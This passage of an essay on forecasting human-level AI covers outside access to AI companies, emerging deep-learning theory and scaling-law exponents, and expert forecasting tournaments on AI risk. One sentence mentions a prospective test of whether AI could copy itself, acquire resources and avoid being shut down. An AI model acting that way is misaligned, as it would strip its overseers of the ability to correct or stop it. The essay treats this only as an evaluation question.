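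Forecasts can change quickly when outsiders get access to an AI company. METR's stay at Anthropic revealed an acceleration that was not visible from released models, and the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier within days. This is a strong argument for giving outsiders access to the other companies too, because nobody can tell from one company's records whether the whole field has accelerated.

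Sarma and colleagues are least hopeful that research can settle how fast capable AI would transform the economy. Denmark's labour market showed almost no effect from AI through early 2024. People who expect slow change can cite this, but people who expect rapid change can reply that electricity also took decades to raise productivity. The question may stay open until much more capable systems meet real obstacles such as regulation. The answer affects forecasts of transformative AI but not of when human-level AI will first exist.

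### A theory of deep learning

Forecasters might learn from a theory of deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, how far present methods can go, much as steam engineers eventually got a formula for the most work an engine could do. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, argue that such a theory is emerging and propose to call it learning mechanics. Like the physics of gases, it would predict overall quantities, such as a network's average error, without tracking every part.

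Theory has already made it cheaper to tune large neural networks. The best learning rate, which sets how large a step the network takes at each update, normally changes as networks get wider. Theorists found a way to keep the best rate nearly constant by studying what happens as the width approaches infinity. Engineers can therefore tune a small model and use the same settings on a large one. Simon and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not fully explain why this works so well at practical sizes. Still, this kind of work is relevant to estimating the returns to research, because AI could speed up its own development more easily if small experiments predicted the results of large ones.

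The theory is weaker on scaling laws. Simon and colleagues say no theory can yet predict the exponents in these laws (a and b in Hoffmann's formula) across realistic settings.

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have made a start with b, which describes how error falls as the training text grows. Their argument runs as follows:

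1. The statistical link between two words (strictly, tokens) gets weaker as the distance n between them grows, in proportion to n^(−β).
2. In a training text of D tokens, random noise hides any link weaker than about 1/√D. The model can therefore learn to use words only up to a distance of about D^(1/(2β)).
3. Knowing more of the preceding text makes the next word easier to predict. The avoidable error falls in proportion to n^(−γ).
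4. Putting the distance from step 2 into step 3 gives an avoidable error proportional to D^(−γ/(2β)), so b is γ/(2β).

For example, if γ were 0.3 and β were 1, b would be 0.15, and ten times as much text would reduce the avoidable error by 29%. Cagnetta and colleagues estimated γ and β for a set of AI-written short stories and a set of Wikipedia articles, then trained small models on each. The predicted exponents matched the measured ones well.

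This is an advance because nothing in the formula is adjusted to fit the final curve. But Cagnetta and colleagues could not count γ directly from the text, so they estimated it from how accurately trained models predicted the next word. The argument also assumes that a model quickly learns whatever is within its reach, which they expect to fail for simpler kinds of network. They tested it on only two bodies of text, and only in cases where data, rather than model size or computation, limited performance.

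Most importantly, the formula predicts a model's error rather than its abilities, so even a complete theory of scaling laws would not let a forecaster work out whether a future model could run a café. Simon and colleagues compare their project to physics and the study of mechanisms inside trained networks to biology. They compare research on models' abilities to psychology, which they place farthest from their own work.

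They list ten open problems, including the scaling exponents, and expect a theory to solve them within a decade. They note that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. AI might speed this up, although they think breakthroughs will come from people working with AI rather than from AI alone. For now, the theory is more likely to help engineers train models than to help anyone predict when human-level AI will arrive.

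### Whether evidence brings forecasters together

Better evidence narrows the range of expert opinion only if the experts agree about what it means. Two projects by the Forecasting Research Institute tested whether discussion could bring people's views closer together. In one of them, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts forecast the chances of catastrophes and explained their reasons from June to October 2022. They were rewarded both for accuracy and for persuading others. They still disagreed widely at the end. The median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave 3%.

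The institute then brought together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed sharply about AI, and had them work through their differences in April and May 2023. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group at 0.12%. Neither group moved much towards the other.

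The participants also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds. One of the best was whether an organisation like METR would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20.

Both projects were mainly about risk, so they are indirect evidence about timelines. People who agree on when human-level AI will arrive can still disagree about whether it will be dangerous. But part of the dispute was about speed. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) reports that some sceptics saw a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. Over that period, the sceptical group's median was 30% and the worried group's was 40%, although these figures covered a wider set of bad outcomes than the forecasts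 for 2100.

Forecasters may find it easier to agree on timelines, because they get relevant news every few months. Sarma and colleagues say that the spread between optimistic and pessimistic dates has narrowed as forecasts have moved earlier. That is some evidence of convergence, but forecasters' median dates can move closer together while each forecaster remains just as unsure.

Practice helps some forecasters. In the second year of Jacob Steinhardt's benchmark contest, machine-learning researchers forecast progress more accurately than in the first, while superforecasters still underestimated it. Regular contests on questions that resolve within two years would show whose forecasts to trust about next year's AI, though perhaps not about human-level AI.

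Sarma and colleagues also raise a deeper objection, drawn from the historian of science Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn described an early stage in which people in a field don't agree on which questions matter or what counts as evidence. If AI forecasting is at that stage, more data may not settle its disputes, and people may have to wait for an idea that changes which questions they ask.

The objection has some force for the sufficiency question, since no further test of OpenAI's o3 could settle whether its training method was a refinement or a new idea. But forecasters need to know how long the next such advance will take, whichever label it gets. Researchers can measure the answers to other questions, such as whether the length of messy tasks AI can complete is growing, or whether ten times as many AI researchers can achieve much with the same chips. People who disagree about intelligence could still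 write down beforehand how each result would change their forecast dates.

### Answers that come too late

A study also has to finish before human-level AI arrives. In the example of the two equally likely answers, if present methods are enough, human-level AI has an even chance of arriving within five years. A five-year study would then have an even chance of finishing too late, and a ten-year study would almost certainly finish too late.

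If present methods are not enough, human-level AI will take longer to arrive, but no experiment can prove that an idea is missing, because the next refinement might always work. The evidence builds up gradually as years pass without human-level AI. If arrival times follow normal distributions in both cases, eight such years would lower the forecaster's probability that present methods are enough from 50% to 15%, and eleven would lower it to 3%. Research is useful for planning only if it gives an answer sooner than waiting would. This favours paired tests and trials of research speed-up, which could produce results within a year or two, over a general theory.

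Some questions may be impossible to answer in advance. Wiblin notes that nobody knows how wide a range of skills AI needs to carry on AI research by itself. It might need the insight of the very best researchers, or many fast AIs with fairly ordinary research ability might be enough. A company may find out only by handing the research over to AI, and by then the forecast would be of little use.

Sarma and colleagues accept that on the shortest timelines most of the research they recommend would come too late to matter. They recommend it anyway, because lacking ways to measure AI when they are needed would be far worse than building ones that turn out to be unnecessary.
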